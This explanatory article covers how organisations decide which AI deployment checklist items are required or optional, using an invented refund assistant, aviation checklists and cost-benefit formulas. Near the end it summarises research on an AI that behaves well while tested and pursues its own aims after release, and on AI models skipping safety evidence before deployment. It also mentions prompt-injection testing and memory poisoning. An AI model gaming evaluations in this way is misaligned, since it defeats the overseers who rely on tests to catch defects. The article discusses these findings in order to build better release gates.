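# Required and optional items in AI deployment checklists

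## What a deployment checklist is, and what makes an item required

A deployment checklist is a written list of tests, reviews, documents and safeguards that an organisation considers before it releases an AI system. A required (or blocking) item stops the release until the team meets it or a named official formally waives it. An optional (or advisory) item may inform the decision but cannot stop the release by itself.

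People use the word "required" loosely. Two companies can both report that they require a security test, even though one might release a system that failed it and the other might not. Most of the confusion comes from a few distinctions that checklists often don't state.

### Who keeps such lists, and what is on them

Companies and researchers use checklists when they publish models they have trained. A short example is the *Model(s) Release Checklist* from Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share models. It covers topics such as how to upload a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

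Product teams used launch checklists well before they released language models. Google's *Launch Coordination Checklist*, from about 2005, covers servers, expected traffic, load tests and what happens when a machine fails. Google's *Reliable Product Launches at Scale* describes a dedicated team that goes through such a list with the developers and approves the launches it judges safe. A team releasing a machine-learning model also needs items about the model and its data, such as whether the model beats a simple alternative and how staff will notice if its accuracy falls.

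Public agencies write longer lists. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) has 148 criteria covering design to decommissioning, of which 90 are required and 58 recommended. Functional testing, checks for bias and a phased roll-out are required. Red-team testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, is only recommended, and so is a mechanism for returning to the last stable version. An agency can therefore meet the standard without either of these, but it must do failure testing and check for well-known vulnerabilities.

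A hospital that buys a diagnostic model has to ask whether the model works on the hospital's patients, who will monitor it, and how staff can switch it off. Hospitals already use checklists in clinical work. For example, a nurse may go through the steps for inserting a central line while the doctor confirms each one.

### An example: the refund assistant

Suppose a retailer wants to release a customer-service assistant, a language model that answers customers by chat and can issue refunds. The retailer's checklist has eight items. The retailer and all the numbers here are invented.

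| Item | What the team does | What counts as meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | Puts 1,000 past customer questions to the assistant | At least 95% of the answers are right |
| Test against malicious instructions | Sends 200 messages designed to trick the assistant into paying refunds that company policy forbids | At most 2 of the 200 succeed |
| Refund cap enforced outside the model | Sets the payment system to reject any refund above £100 from the assistant | A request for £101 fails, whatever the assistant writes |
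| Privacy review | Shows a privacy officer which customer data the assistant can read and store | The officer approves |
| Rehearsed rollback | Practises moving all customers back to human staff | The move takes under 15 minutes |
| Named on-call owner | Picks a person to answer alarms at any hour | A name and a working phone number are on the rota |
| Comparison across languages | Repeats the accuracy test in each of four languages | No set result; the team reports the differences |
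| Written documentation | Describes what the assistant does and where it fails | The finished document is on file |

The 95% in the accuracy test is a pass mark, the result that an item must reach. A list can require a test without setting a pass mark, as with the comparison across languages. The refund cap is a safeguard rather than a test. The team uses tests to learn about the assistant before release, while the cap limits the size of any single refund after release, whatever a customer talks the assistant into.

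An item's trigger is the fact about a system or its use that makes the item apply. Here the power to pay out money is the trigger for the refund cap, so an assistant that only told customers the opening hours would not need the cap. Google builds triggers into its launch list by pairing each question with an action. If a service stores persistent data, the developers must set up backups. If a user could abuse the service, they must limit how often anyone can call it. A team that answers "no" skips the action, so a mistaken "no" leaves out the safeguard without anyone having decided against it.

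The Australian agency has issued an addendum on "agentic" AI, meaning systems that can plan tasks and trigger actions autonomously. Digital Watch's *Australia issues guidance for government use of agentic AI* reports that the addendum offers best-practice advice and that the requirements of the main standard still apply. An Australian government agency with a refund assistant would therefore find its requirements in the main standard.

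A gate is a point in the release process that a system may pass only if stated conditions hold. The retailer might have one gate before a trial with its own employees and another before it opens the assistant to all customers. Some gates are automated. In *A Practical Guide to Maintaining Machine Learning in Production*, Yan recommends testing each retrained model on data held back from its training. If the model fails, the release software should halt and leave the old model in place. Yan explains, "Better to have a stale model in production than a misbehaving one." At other gates a person decides, and it matters whom that person works for. Google's launch engineers belong to the department responsible for reliability, which gives them an incentive to put reliability ahead of other concerns.

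The last basic term is the waiver, a recorded decision by a named official to excuse a system from a required item in one case. A waiver differs from ignoring the item because it leaves a record of who made the decision.

### Four things that people call "required"

Suppose the retailer plans to launch on Monday, but in the test against malicious instructions, 6 of the 200 messages produced a forbidden refund, more than the 2 allowed. The test is marked "required" on the checklist. Whether the assistant launches depends on which of four things the retailer meant by "required".

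The checklist may have required only that the team run the test. The team did, so the assistant launches on Monday, unchanged, with a report on file that 3% of the attacks worked. The report is useful because the managers now know about the weakness and cannot later claim that nobody looked. But under this reading the result is only advisory, because the checklist does not require anyone to act on it.

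It may have meant that the assistant must pass. In that case, the assistant can't launch on Monday, and nobody has the authority to launch it anyway. The team repairs the assistant and tests it again until at most 2 attacks succeed. Under this rule, the launch depends heavily on the pass mark and on who chose the 200 messages. With a pass mark of 10, the same assistant would have launched on time. If the team keeps retesting with the same 200 messages, it may end up with an assistant that resists those messages and few others.

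The retailer may instead have meant that the team must meet the item unless an official waives it, which is the definition of a required item. The director of operations reads the result, notes that the payment system will reject anything above £100, and signs a waiver. The assistant launches on Monday with the same 6 failures it would have had if the team had only needed to run the test. But now a particular person has accepted the risk, for a stated reason, and can be asked about it afterwards. The protection this gives depends on how readily directors sign waivers.

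Finally, it may have meant that the team must meet the item by some date after release, say within 30 days. The assistant again launches on Monday, and for up to a month customers use a system that has failed its test. The item does not prevent the launch, so it is optional unless missing the deadline has a consequence, such as the retailer switching the assistant off on day 31. Some items, however, can only be met after release. For example, the Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to test their systems periodically after deployment.

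Most items on the retailer's list have the same ambiguity. The privacy item might require only that the review take place, which would let the assistant launch over the officer's objections, or it might require the officer's approval. A rollback might count as rehearsed even if staff tried the procedure only once and it took two hours. The on-call owner item is an exception, because putting a name on the rota both completes the item and passes it. An item is clear only when a reader can tell from it what the team must do, what result the team must get, by when, and who (if anyone) may excuse the item.

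### "Must", "should" and "may"

Writers of technical standards settled decades ago on a convention for marking what is required and what is optional. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), usually known as RFC 2119, defines a few ordinary words for use in internet specifications. "Must", "required" and "shall" mark an absolute requirement. "Should" and "recommended" mean that there may be valid reasons to ignore an item in particular circumstances, but anyone who does so has to understand and weigh the full implications first. "May" marks an item as optional, so each vendor can choose whether to include it.

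These words do not match the two kinds of checklist item exactly. RFC 2119 has no waivers, so a required item that an official can waive is weaker than a "must" but stronger than a "should". If the retailer's list reads "the team should rehearse the rollback", the team can skip the rehearsal after thinking it over, without a signature or a record, and nobody can hold up the launch on that ground alone. A "should" is therefore an optional item that the team still has to consider before skipping. A team under pressure will tend to read "should" as "may" unless somebody asks it to write down its reasons.

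Bradner also wanted authors to use the strong words sparingly, where systems could not otherwise work together or where behaviour could cause harm, and never just to impose a favourite method. By that standard, the retailer can write that the payment system must reject refunds above £100, but it should not write that the team must use a particular vendor's filter to stop malicious messages if another filter works as well. Bradner also asked authors to explain the security consequences of ignoring an item, because most people who follow a specification lack the experience of those who wrote it.

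How binding a "must" is also depends on the document that contains it. Hugging Face calls the steps on its release list both "essential" and "best practices", but they are advice, which it supports by noting that a good release can make a model more visible. The Australian standard is stricter, since agencies must satisfy every required criterion to meet it. But whether missing one stops a release depends on the agency's own rules.

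Microsoft's *ML model production checklist*, part of the company's engineering playbook for machine learning, is openly advisory. It has eleven questions for teams that have trained a model and are considering deploying it. The questions include whether the model has a baseline to beat, whether the team has analysed how its data are distributed, how it will monitor performance, and whether it has considered ethical concerns. Microsoft warns that teams may be unable to check every item in some scenarios, and advises them to go through the whole list anyway and make informed decisions.

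One of the eleven questions, about ground truth, shows why Microsoft might have avoided "must". Ground truth is the set of correct answers against which a team can score a model's output. For a sales forecast, the team learns the ground truth when the sales happen. For a system that recommends products, the team usually can't identify the ideal recommendation, and Microsoft suggests using proxies such as whether the customer clicked. If ground truth were a required item, nearly every recommender would fail it, including those fit for release. Stopping a system that is fit for release is a false block, and the harm from false blocks is one factor in deciding which items to require.

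The drawback of an advisory checklist is that a team can find a problem and carry on without fixing it. Some of Microsoft's questions come close to setting a pass mark. For example, the model should do better than a baseline, which may be as crude as always giving the most common answer. If 70% of a set of pictures show cats, a program that always answers "cat" scores 70%, and a real classifier should beat that. But a team whose model fell short could note the result and proceed. Even the "hard limits" that teams are to set for performance, speed and cost are meant to inform trade-offs. The guidance also includes the case of a classifier that is right 80% of the time overall but only 55% of the time for people aged 20 to 30. The retailer's comparison across languages might reveal a similar gap, and in neither case would the team have to close it. The only firm statement is under the question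 on ethics, where Microsoft writes that every machine-learning project goes through its Responsible AI process, a separate procedure.

Elsewhere in the playbook, Microsoft's *Proposed ML Process* lists a completed readiness checklist as a typical output of the stage before monitoring. If the checklist is advisory, "completed" can mean only that the team has considered the questions, so the retailer's assistant could have a completed checklist despite the 6 successful attacks against it.

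### Reading a list out and confirming finished work

Checklists also differ in when people use them. In *Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists*, a study for NASA, Degani and Wiener (1990) described two main methods that pilots use. With a "do-list", one pilot reads out each item and the other carries it out before they move to the next. With "challenge-response", the pilots first set up the aircraft from memory, then use the list to verify the critical items.

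Challenge-response gives two chances to get each item right, once during the set-up and once during the check. A do-list gives only one, so a skipped item can easily go unnoticed if something interrupts the sequence, but it does not rely on anyone knowing the procedure. Flight Test Safety's *Developing Critical Checklists Tutorial Part Three* ties the choice mainly to how practised the team is, because confirming afterwards is most efficient when everyone knows the work well. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) describes the same split in airliners. Crews use their normal checklists mostly to confirm steps they have memorised, and use emergency and fault checklists mostly to guide them through steps they have not.

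An AI release needs both a list for confirming finished work and a procedure to follow step by step. By the time the retailer's managers meet to approve the assistant, the team has spent weeks on the tests and reviews, and the eight items are there to confirm that this work is done. The rollback procedure needs every step written in order, because whoever is on call may open it for the first time at three in the morning, while the assistant is paying out money it shouldn't.

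Confirming can also fail, because people can answer without looking. In *Cockpit Checklists*, a later journal article on the same research, Degani and Wiener reported watching 42 crews over 72 flights. Some pilots gave the correct response as soon as they heard the challenge, without checking the control's position. Others ran through the list from memory with the card still in its slot. When lists were long, crews tended to perform the items while reading them, which saved time but removed the second check.

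Length therefore affects safety, and people disagree about what belongs on a list. Some argue that if the purpose is to verify the aircraft's set-up, the list should cover the whole set-up. Others argue that crews are more likely to skip or rush a long list, so it should include only the items whose omission would do direct harm. Degani and Wiener doubted that the industry could ever agree on which items those were. From engine start to take-off, one airline's Boeing 757 checklist had 50 items and another's had 13. Google had the same trouble with its launch checklist, and at one point nobody could add a question without a vice president's approval.

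Splitting a long list across several gates makes each part shorter, but a team that skips a gate may miss the items on its list. In Detroit in 1987, an airliner's crew skipped the taxi checklist and went straight to the take-off checklist. As Boorman recounts, only the taxi checklist included setting the flaps. The first officer read the take-off items, the aircraft took off with its flaps unset, and 156 people died. Similarly, if the retailer puts its test against malicious instructions on the list for the employee trial, and the team skips the trial, the list for the public launch will look complete even though the test was not run.

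Boeing's electronic checklist for the 777 deals with some of these errors by not relying on the crew for certain answers. The display brings up the next normal checklist in the sequence, and for many controls the line turns green only when the aircraft senses that the switch is in the right position. The retailer's release software could similarly read the test score directly from the test system, so that nobody at the meeting has to vouch for it. This would work for the accuracy test and the refund cap, but not for the privacy review, which depends on a person's judgement.

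## When an item is worth requiring

An organisation should require an item when the harm this prevents outweighs the added work and the delays to systems that were fit for release. That depends largely on what the team would have done without the rule. If the team would have run the test and fixed whatever it found, requiring the test changes nothing.

### The gain from requiring one item

The table assigns a letter to each quantity in this comparison and shows invented values for two items from the retailer's list.

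| Letter | Meaning | Test against malicious instructions | Written documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the defect is present | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| d | Chance that this item finds the defect when no other item would | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| L | Loss avoided by fixing the defect before release | $500,000 | $20,000 |
| c | Cost of the check | $5,000 | $2,000 |
| f | False-block rate: chance that the item stops a sound system | 0.05 | 0 |
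| D | Cost of one false block | $40,000 | none |
| q | Chance that the team would do the item and act on it anyway | 0.7 | 0.5 |

One launch in ten has the weakness to malicious instructions, and in 60% of those launches this test finds it when no other item would. That is 6% of all launches. Each time, the test saves $500,000, so its average benefit is $30,000 per launch.

The test costs $5,000 to run. Sound assistants make up 90% of launches, and the test wrongly fails 5% of them. Each false block costs $40,000 in delay and needless repairs, so false blocks cost an average of $1,800 per launch. Subtracting both costs leaves $23,200, the value of running the test and acting on the result.

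But the team would have done that in 70% of launches anyway. The requirement matters only in the other 30%, so it gains 0.3 × $23,200, or $6,960 per launch. In letters, the gain from requiring an item is:

(1 − q) × [p·d·L − c − (1 − p)·f·D]

For the documentation, p·d·L is $400, while writing it costs $2,000. Requiring it therefore loses $1,600 whenever a team would otherwise have skipped it, or $800 per launch on average.

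If the amount in square brackets is negative, the check costs more than it saves, and the team has no reason to do it. If the amount is positive, the check is worth doing, and q determines how much a rule adds. The formula leaves out the cost of proving compliance, which a rule imposes on every team, including teams that needed no rule. Suppose the proof takes $500 of staff time. At q = 0.7 this hardly matters. But at q = 0.99 the gain from requiring the test against malicious instructions is only $232, so the retailer should leave it optional, even though it is an excellent test.

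Compiler warnings at Google are an example of a low q. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* reports that developers ignored warnings from the compiler, the program that turns their code into runnable software. So the compiler team corrected every existing instance of a problem across the company's code, then turned the warning into an error that stopped the build until the developer fixed the problem.

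L should include losses to customers and bystanders. A retailer that counts only its own losses will find few privacy checks worth requiring.

L also varies between systems, so an item can be worth requiring for one and not for another. The documentation would break even at an L of $100,000, so an organisation might require it for a system that decides on loans and leave it optional for one that searches the staff handbook. Many organisations therefore sort their systems into risk tiers. Systems in the same tier share the same required items because their possible harms are similar.

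Whether an item is worth requiring can also depend on scale. In *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?*, Srivastava (2026) uses the invented example of a refund agent. One percent of its actions are unsafe attempts, and each one that gets through costs $200. At the pilot's 300 cases a day, the expected loss without any control is $219,000 a year, within the company's $300,000 limit. At 1,644 cases a day, the expected loss is $1.2 million, and the company has to stop about 75% of the unsafe attempts to stay within the limit. A control that was reasonably optional in the pilot becomes necessary at the higher volume, even though the agent is the same.

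Doctors use a similar calculation to decide whether to test a patient. Pauker and Kassirer devised it in the 1970s, and *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* (de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues, 2023) gives formulas for the lowest chance of disease at which a test is worthwhile. Before counting the cost of the test itself, that chance is f·D / (f·D + d·L) in the letters used here, or 0.7% for the test against malicious instructions. Including the $5,000 cost raises it to 2.3%. If the retailer believes that fewer than 2.3% of its launches have the weakness, it should not require the test.

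There is also an upper threshold, above which a doctor should treat the patient without testing first. The equivalent in a release is a safeguard that the team installs without checking whether the system needs it, such as the retailer's refund cap, since people will almost certainly try to trick an assistant that pays out money.

### Where the numbers come from

An organisation can estimate p from its past releases. *ProdPilot* (2026) describes a release tool that uses records of 684 real deployments to estimate whether a software project will deploy. An earlier readiness scale for machine learning relied on reviewers to judge each system against criteria. Records work well for common failures, such as a project that won't deploy, but few organisations have that many records of serious harm.

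A team can estimate d by planting defects and counting how many the item finds. Srivastava calculates that if a check catches all 29 planted attacks, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of attacks like those. To show with the same confidence that it catches at least 95%, the team needs 59 attacks with no misses, or 93 with one miss. The team needs separate evidence for p and f, because planted attacks don't measure how often real users attack or how often the check blocks honest users.

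A team can often raise d by spending more on c. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) contrasts safety tests that try each prompt once or three times with tests that repeat the same prompt many times. Language models vary their answers, so a malicious message might work only 5% of the time. A single try would usually miss it, but 50 independent tries would have a 92% chance of catching it. If an assistant has thousands of users, they will in effect make those 50 tries soon after release.

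The simplest way to measure f is to run the gate on a system that has not changed, because every alarm is then false. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) did this by splitting the data from an unchanged system and comparing the parts. A simple statistical test on individual messages raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because messages from the same user resemble each other and a few heavy users could shift the results. With corrected methods, the gate's seven measures together raised a false alarm 4.5% of the time. A team that adopted the simple test without this trial would have blocked nearly every release.

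Judging a gate requires knowing how often it blocks sound systems as well as how many defects it catches. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that a gate that rejects everything is worthless, even though it never certifies a defective system. A gate that accepts everything is worse, because it never blocks a sound system but certifies all the defective ones.

The rates can differ widely between checks that look alike. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives counts for checks on AI agents' individual actions. A check on whether a customer was eligible to cancel blocked 161 actions, all correctly. A check that the agent had read a record before changing it blocked 90 actions, but 20 of those were fine. These checks operate while the agent is running, but a team could audit its release gates the same way and let only the more precise ones block a release.

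The best evidence for q is what teams did while the item was optional. Google interviewed 36 of its machine-learning teams about 28 recommended tests, and no test was used by more than 80% of the teams. But q also depends on whether teams act on the results. In 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing warnings from FindBugs, a tool that looks for likely bugs in code. They reviewed 3,954 warnings and filed bug reports for 44% of them, but fixed 16%. Many of the bugs were real but too minor to be worth fixing, so a low q can also be a sign that L is small.

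Teams sometimes do well without requirements. *Maturity Framework for Enhancing Machine Learning Quality* (2025) reports that quality improved in every system whose team joined a voluntary scoring scheme, though teams that volunteer probably have a higher q than others. The company in the paper also closed some gaps by building safeguards into a shared platform, so that every system on it had them without extra work. This kind of automation lowers c and raises q, and it is usually better than a rule where it is possible.

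### Combining the results of several items

An organisation with several items on its checklist needs a way to turn the results into one decision. The simplest rule, already implied by the word "required", is to release the system only if it passes every item. Under this rule, an excellent accuracy score can't make up for a failed security test. The main drawback is that a narrow miss is treated like a disastrous one. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a gate that addresses this. The release goes ahead if every measure reaches its pass mark, and the software rejects it if any measure falls far below its mark, for instance under 70% of it. Engineers review the cases in between and decide.

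A weighted total adds up scores multiplied by their importance, so strong areas can make up for weak ones. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) gives three sets of weights for scoring language-model applications. Policy compliance has a weight of 0.25 in the most cautious set and 0.15 in the set that favours speed. An assistant that violated policy every time but was otherwise perfect would score 0.75 with the first set and 0.85 with the second. Maiorano avoids this by also making policy compliance a required item. When Maiorano removed the safety instructions from two ticket-handling systems, their policy pass rates fell by more than 90 percentage points, and the harness rejected both.

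A weighted total can also hide missing results. Maiorano's formula averages whichever measures are present, so a team could raise its score by leaving out a test it would fail. Maiorano lists the missing measures next to the score, but a manager who looks only at the total won't see them.

Small differences in the rule can reverse the verdict. Srivastava tried a public code sample from Amazon Web Services that scores AI projects. An invented project with a risk rating of 25 out of 25 received a "conditional go", because the code rejected a project only if three conditions all held. According to the sample's documentation, any one of those conditions was enough to reject a project, so this one would have received a "no go".

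*The ML Test Score*, a 2017 Google paper by Breck, Cai and colleagues, divides 28 tests into four sections of seven, covering the data, the model, the infrastructure and monitoring after launch. A team earns half a point for running a test by hand and circulating the documented results, and a full point if a system runs the test automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four section totals instead of their sum. A score of zero suggests a research project, and a score above 5 means exceptional testing.

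Suppose a team has automated every test for data, model and infrastructure, but only one of the seven for monitoring. The team has 22 of 28 points, an average of 5.5 per section, which would put it in the top band. But its ML Test Score is 1, its monitoring total, and that band indicates possible "serious holes in reliability". The low score is more useful because thorough tests before launch won't alert anyone if the model's accuracy collapses a month later. The team can raise the score only by working on monitoring.

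An engineer who improves a section other than the weakest sees no change in the score. Breck and colleagues admitted this drawback and didn't know how it would affect the use of the rubric.

The minimum also doesn't prevent gaps within a section, where the points are added together. One monitoring test checks whether the model receives the same data in live use as it did in training. Breck and colleagues called this perhaps the most important and least implemented test, since mismatches had caused problems for many Google teams. A team could skip it, automate the other six monitoring tests, and still score 6 for the section. The score also gives credit for running a test regardless of the result. It measures preparation well, but is a poor basis by itself for deciding whether to deploy.

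A little evidence suggests that an agent's lowest score predicts failure better than an average of its scores. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) gave twelve configurations of AI agents four scores each, for behaviour, for instructions and data, for compliance and for governance. In separate tests, four passed and eight failed. Ranking them by their lowest score would have put all four that passed above all eight that failed. One healthcare agent that failed, built on a small model, had scored 52 for behaviour and 92 or 93 for everything else. Its plain average was 82, higher than the 80.5 of a finance agent that passed, whose lowest score was 72. Bousetouane's index uses a geometric mean, which pulls the total towards the low scores, but it still gave both agents 80.

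Twelve configurations are too few to settle the matter, and Bousetouane works for the company that makes the scoring tool. The tool also caps the score of any agent with a critical fault, but every agent that had one already scored below the cap, so the experiment cannot show whether such caps help.

A sensible compromise is to require a few items and score the rest. In *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, Browne and Bailey (2025) propose something similar for military AI, with a minimum standard on each of five criteria, including whether operators are trained to use the system. A low score on a criterion such as alignment with commanders' intentions should stop deployment. In urgent cases, commanders might accept a known shortfall on other criteria.

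### How false blocks add up

When a system must pass every item, each additional item raises the chance of wrongly blocking a sound system. The table shows the share of sound systems that at least one item would wrongly block, assuming errors on different items are independent.

| False-block rate of each item | 5 items | 10 items | 20 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 2% | 10% | 18% | 33% |
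| 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |

If each required item wrongly fails 2% of sound systems, and these errors are independent, a sound system has about a 90% chance of passing five items (0.98^5) and a 67% chance of passing 20. With 20 items, then, about a third of sound systems are stopped by mistake. A committee that approves items one at a time may never notice the total, because each item looks reasonable on its own.

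Google has this problem with ordinary software. *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reported that about 1.5% of test runs were "flaky", meaning that the same test both passed and failed on the same code. An average project had to pass all of its roughly 1,000 tests before release, so Micco expected about 15 failures unrelated to the code. One remedy was to report a failure only when a test failed three times in a row. This removes most false blocks, but a 15-minute test then takes 45 minutes to reveal a real fault, and developers have less reason to repair unreliable tests.

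Another remedy is to demand more accuracy from checks that block, as Google does with its code checkers. A check may stop the build only if it never does so for correct code. A check that only comments during code review may be wrong up to 10% of the time, counting any comment that developers didn't act on as wrong. Google's review tool analysed about 50,000 changes a day in 2018, so a blocking check that wrongly stopped just 1% of them would hold up 500 sound changes a day.

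Tests of AI models often overlap. If several tests tend to fail the same sound models, they block fewer sound models in total than the table suggests. But flawed models that pass one test also tend to pass the others, so each extra test catches fewer of them. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) calculates the effect for an organisation that wants 99% of the models it releases to be good. With independent tests, it needs 8 tests and keeps 66% of the good models. At a correlation of 0.5, it needs 5,182 tests and keeps fewer than 10%. Adding more tests of the same kind is therefore a poor way to make a gate stricter. Overlap is also why d counts only the defects that no other item would find.

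An organisation can also require a model to pass only some of its tests, say 18 out of 20. *The Price of Correlated Tests* finds that, among rules of this type that meet the organisation's reliability target, the most lenient keeps the most good models. Such a rule suits tests that are noisy measures of the same thing. It would be dangerous for the retailer's list, because an assistant that passed the other seven items could be released without a refund cap.

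### Objections to the rule

The formula needs a value for L, but nobody has good data on disasters that have not happened. For a rare and very large harm, p is also a guess, and multiplying two guesses can justify almost any decision. It helps to calculate how likely a defect must be for the check to be worth its cost. Suppose a check costs $50,000, never blocks a sound system, and would catch half the cases of a defect that could do $1 billion of harm. The check is worth doing if more than 1 system in 10,000 has the defect. The managers then only have to decide whether the chance is above or below that figure.

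This may still be too hard, because people are bad at judging small chances. De Rooij and colleagues compared two ways of setting the probability of tuberculosis above which doctors should treat a patient without further tests. Doctors who relied on intuition typically put it at 20% to 50%, while the formula gave 2% to 3%. Some of the gap may be error, since deaths from the treatment are rare and hard to estimate. But doctors also seemed to give more weight to a death they had caused than to one they had failed to prevent, which the basic formula ignores. So a large gap between the formula's result and experienced people's judgment is a reason to recheck both.

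Expected loss also doesn't show how large the worst loss could be. A 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $100 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of $100,000, but only the first could bankrupt the retailer. The retailer may reasonably pay more than the formula suggests to rule out the $100 million loss, for instance with a limit on total refunds per day.

Another objection to the formula is that it treats q as unrelated to p, when teams may be more likely to skip optional items if defects are likely. A team that is behind schedule has probably made more mistakes and has less time to look for them. Suppose that 10% of all launches have the weakness to malicious instructions, but that the figure is 20% among launches where the team would skip the test. Changing p from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the gain from requiring the test from $6,960 to $16,020 per launch. On the other hand, experienced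 teams may skip the test because they know it isn't needed. If only 2% of the launches where the team would skip the test have the weakness, requiring it loses $288 per launch. The right value for p is therefore the chance of a defect among launches where the team would skip the item, which an organisation can estimate by testing a sample of them.

The little evidence available suggests that effort influences what teams skip more than risk does. The test that Breck and colleagues thought most important was rare partly because it was difficult. Many teams did release new models to a small share of users first, usually because their software made this easy. One team without such software tried it once and found it so painful that it vowed never to do it again.

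AI models that make release decisions have a similar weakness. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) gave four models from OpenAI and Anthropic simulated deployment decisions in fields such as healthcare and fraud detection. Each model could inspect a safety report or deploy immediately. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure lost 150, and cancelling scored zero. Under this scoring, if inspection deducts no points, the report is worth 15 points when the chance of a problem is 10%, and 105 points when it is 70%. Yet raising the stated chance from 10% to 70% increased the rate of inspection by at most 21 percentage points. In a smaller set of scenarios, all four models always inspected when no points were deducted for it, but their rates fell to between 18% and 72% when inspection deducted 60 points. The models did respond strongly to the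 severity of the possible harm. An organisation that lets AI agents manage releases has good reason to require inspection, because the agents may not look for evidence even when a problem is likely.

A long list may dilute attention, so each new item makes the others less effective. The formula can account for this if c includes the damage to other items. Suppose writing the documentation makes the retailer's team slightly less careful with the malicious-instructions test, and d for that test falls from 0.60 to 0.58. The expected loss then rises by $1,000 per launch, in addition to the documentation's direct cost of $2,000.

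Items that raise false alarms probably do the most damage of this kind. At Google, about 84% of the changes from "pass" to "fail" involved a flaky test, and Micco wrote that people commonly ignored real failures in such tests. *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) similarly describes developers who lose trust in their tests and add code with real faults. A noisy item can therefore have a low d in practice even if it can technically find the defect.

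A team under pressure can also game a pass mark by rerunning the test until it gets lucky. The retailer allows at most 2 successful attacks out of 200. An assistant that gives in to 3% of attacks would average 6, but it has about a 6% chance of passing any one run. If the team runs the test ten times with fresh messages and reports the best result, the chance of a pass is 46%, even if the team fixes nothing. The retailer can prevent this by counting every run and having someone outside the team choose the messages. It can also keep some messages back for a final test, so that the team cannot tune the assistant to them.

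The system itself may also behave differently when tested. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models this as a game between an evaluator and an AI that may have aims of its own. If the AI can tell a test from real use, it can comply during the test and pursue its aims after release. For this defect, d is close to zero, and a stricter pass mark doesn't help. The evaluator needs a test that the AI can't distinguish from deployment, which is much harder to build than a longer list of questions.

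L accounts for harms that cannot be undone, because it is the loss avoided by fixing the defect before release instead of afterwards. L is small if the assistant gives the wrong opening hours, since the retailer can correct them within minutes. It is larger if the assistant reveals customers' addresses to strangers, since no later fix will retrieve them. Srivastava's refund agent shows how much timing can matter. The company has enough staff to review 600 of the 1,644 daily refunds, and they spot 85% of the unsafe ones they see. The expected loss is $828,000 a year if they review refunds before payment, and $1.01 million if they do the same number of reviews after payment and recover half the money they trace.

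Finally, some duties hold regardless of the result of the calculation. Breck and colleagues want teams to be able to add new data sources quickly, but write that privacy "should always take precedence". One of Srivastava's invented projects would process payment-card data without a lawful basis, and no projected profit can make it eligible for a pilot. An organisation should apply duties like these before it calculates anything.

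A company should be careful about what it counts as a duty, because absolute limits can be expensive. In Srivastava's example, the most valuable design for the refund agent has an expected loss of $333,000 a year, slightly above the $300,000 limit. Reducing the volume to 1,400 cases a day brings the loss under the limit, but it gives up $298,000 of net value to avoid $49,000 of expected loss. The company has to accept losing that value if the limit reflects a legal obligation or a promise to customers, but it should reconsider the limit if a manager just picked a round number.

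## How organisations build their lists

Checklist items usually come from a law, a past failure, an exercise in which people imagine failures, or a published standard. The source affects how strong the case for an item is and how easy the item is to remove later.

### Where items come from

Past failures are the strongest reason to include an item, because they prove that a defect can occur and show roughly how much harm it does. Google wants its engineers to justify every question on the launch checklist, ideally with an earlier launch that went badly wrong. For example, some Google products drew launch traffic up to 15 times higher than their teams had estimated. The checklist therefore covers whether a press release or advertisement will accompany the launch, and Google recommends launching in one region or country at a time.

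Most reported problems don't warrant their own checklist item. The Microsoft centre that investigates security reports received more than 11,000 submissions in 2025, according to the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). Just over 600 became full AI safety or security cases, and 28% of reported cases were not vulnerabilities.

Past failures are little help with a new kind of product. Before Android, Google had rarely released software for phones and other devices that it didn't control. It could fix Gmail within hours by sending new code to people's browsers, but it couldn't fix phone software that way. So its launch engineers went through the existing lists with mobile specialists, who decided which sections applied and where new questions were needed.

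Threat modelling is a more systematic way to anticipate failures. A team sets out how a system works, then lists the ways an attacker or a fault could make it do harm. Microsoft has a version for AI agents, which covers misuse of the agent's tools, agents gaining permissions they shouldn't have, and "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false information for the agent to remember. The retailer could discover that it needed its refund cap this way, before losing any money, if someone asked what would happen if a customer talked the assistant into paying £5,000. But a threat model doesn't show how often an attack will happen, and an imaginative team can produce a very long list.

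Laws and standards come from outside the organisation. Microsoft analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws when it last rewrote its internal rules. The company's *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026) notes that it also holds certification under ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, for products that include GitHub Copilot. An organisation can drop an item taken from a voluntary standard if the item costs more than it saves, but it can't drop a legal requirement for that reason.

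### Turning a concern into an item

"Customers might trick the assistant" is a concern that nobody can mark as passed or failed. To turn it into a checklist item, the retailer has to settle the details shown in this table, which uses invented examples.

| Part of the entry | What the retailer writes |
|---|---|
| Reason | In the employee trial, a tester talked the assistant into a forbidden refund |
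| Trigger | The system can pay out money |
| Owner | The head of payment security |
| Evidence | Logs of all 200 test conversations, with the assistant's version number |
| Pass mark | At most 2 of the 200 messages succeed |
| Review date | 1 June, or sooner if a real customer succeeds |

The owner of a checklist item maintains it, updates its test messages and answers questions about them. The owner should not be on the team that wants to launch.

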